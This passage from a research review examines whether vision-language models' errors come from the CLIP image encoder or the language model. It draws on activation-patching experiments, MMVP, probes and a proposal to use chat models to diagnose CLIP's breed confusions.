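This conclusion is weak because of how the test was designed. Each copy replaced the activations of only one token, and the replacements always came from a question with the opposite right answer. For example, when the right answer was "yes" and the model said "no", the test copied activations from a run that correctly ended in "no" and checked whether the model would now say "yes". There is little reason to expect a switch to "yes", even if the copied activations control the answer.

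One attention head in InternVL3 was an exception. In a follow-up test, copying its output corrected 16 of 50 errors. Substituting random values of the same overall size corrected seven, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They replaced the activations of all tokens in one middle layer with those from a picture of the same object in its usual colour. In nine chat models, this changed 60–84% of the answers from the colour shown to the usual colour, while replacing only the last token's activations changed 0–1%. The image tokens accounted for most of the effect, so a null result from a single token doesn't show that a layer's visual information goes unused.

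### Why both sides can be right

The studies that attribute errors to the encoder mostly test different visual features from those that attribute them to the language model. MMVP tests orientation, viewpoint and small parts, using images chosen because CLIP embeds them similarly. *Encoded but Unused* tests colours, materials and shapes, which have common names and often cover many patches. *Encoded but Disconnected* includes results for both kinds of test. When LLaVA-1.5 answered incorrectly, the right answer appeared in the middle layers in 74.5% of cases for the questions about objects, but only 29.5% for MMVP.

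Breeds and species differ from both because a model has to detect small visual differences and match them to the right name. The encoder can miss the differences, or the language model can match them to the wrong name. The estimate of 84.4% therefore can't be applied to confusions between corgis. A chat model may encode that a dog is brown and white without encoding the details that make it a Pembroke.

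### What carries over to CLIP classifiers?

A CLIP classifier has no language model to ignore the evidence, so estimates of how often this happens don't apply to its errors. The nearest equivalent is a readout error. In Chandhok and colleagues' tests of CLIP itself, a probe on the encoder's averaged output scored 94.0% on dogs and 95.0% on birds, 10 and 24 points more than CLIP scored with class names. Part of that gap comes from the probe's training on labelled photos, and part may come from patch information that the class token lacks.

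The weakness behind MMVP applies more directly to CLIP classifiers than to chat models. A classifier uses only the image embedding, so if two pictures have nearly the same embedding, it usually gives them similar scores. A chat model can still detect the difference from the patch tokens.

Chat models could therefore help researchers study CLIP's errors. Suppose CLIP labels a set of Pembrokes as Cardigans, and LLaVA, using the same encoder, names most of them correctly without also calling Cardigans Pembrokes. The patch tokens must then contain evidence of the breed, even though CLIP's label was wrong. If LLaVA also fails, the cause is unclear, because its language model may not have learned how the two breeds differ.
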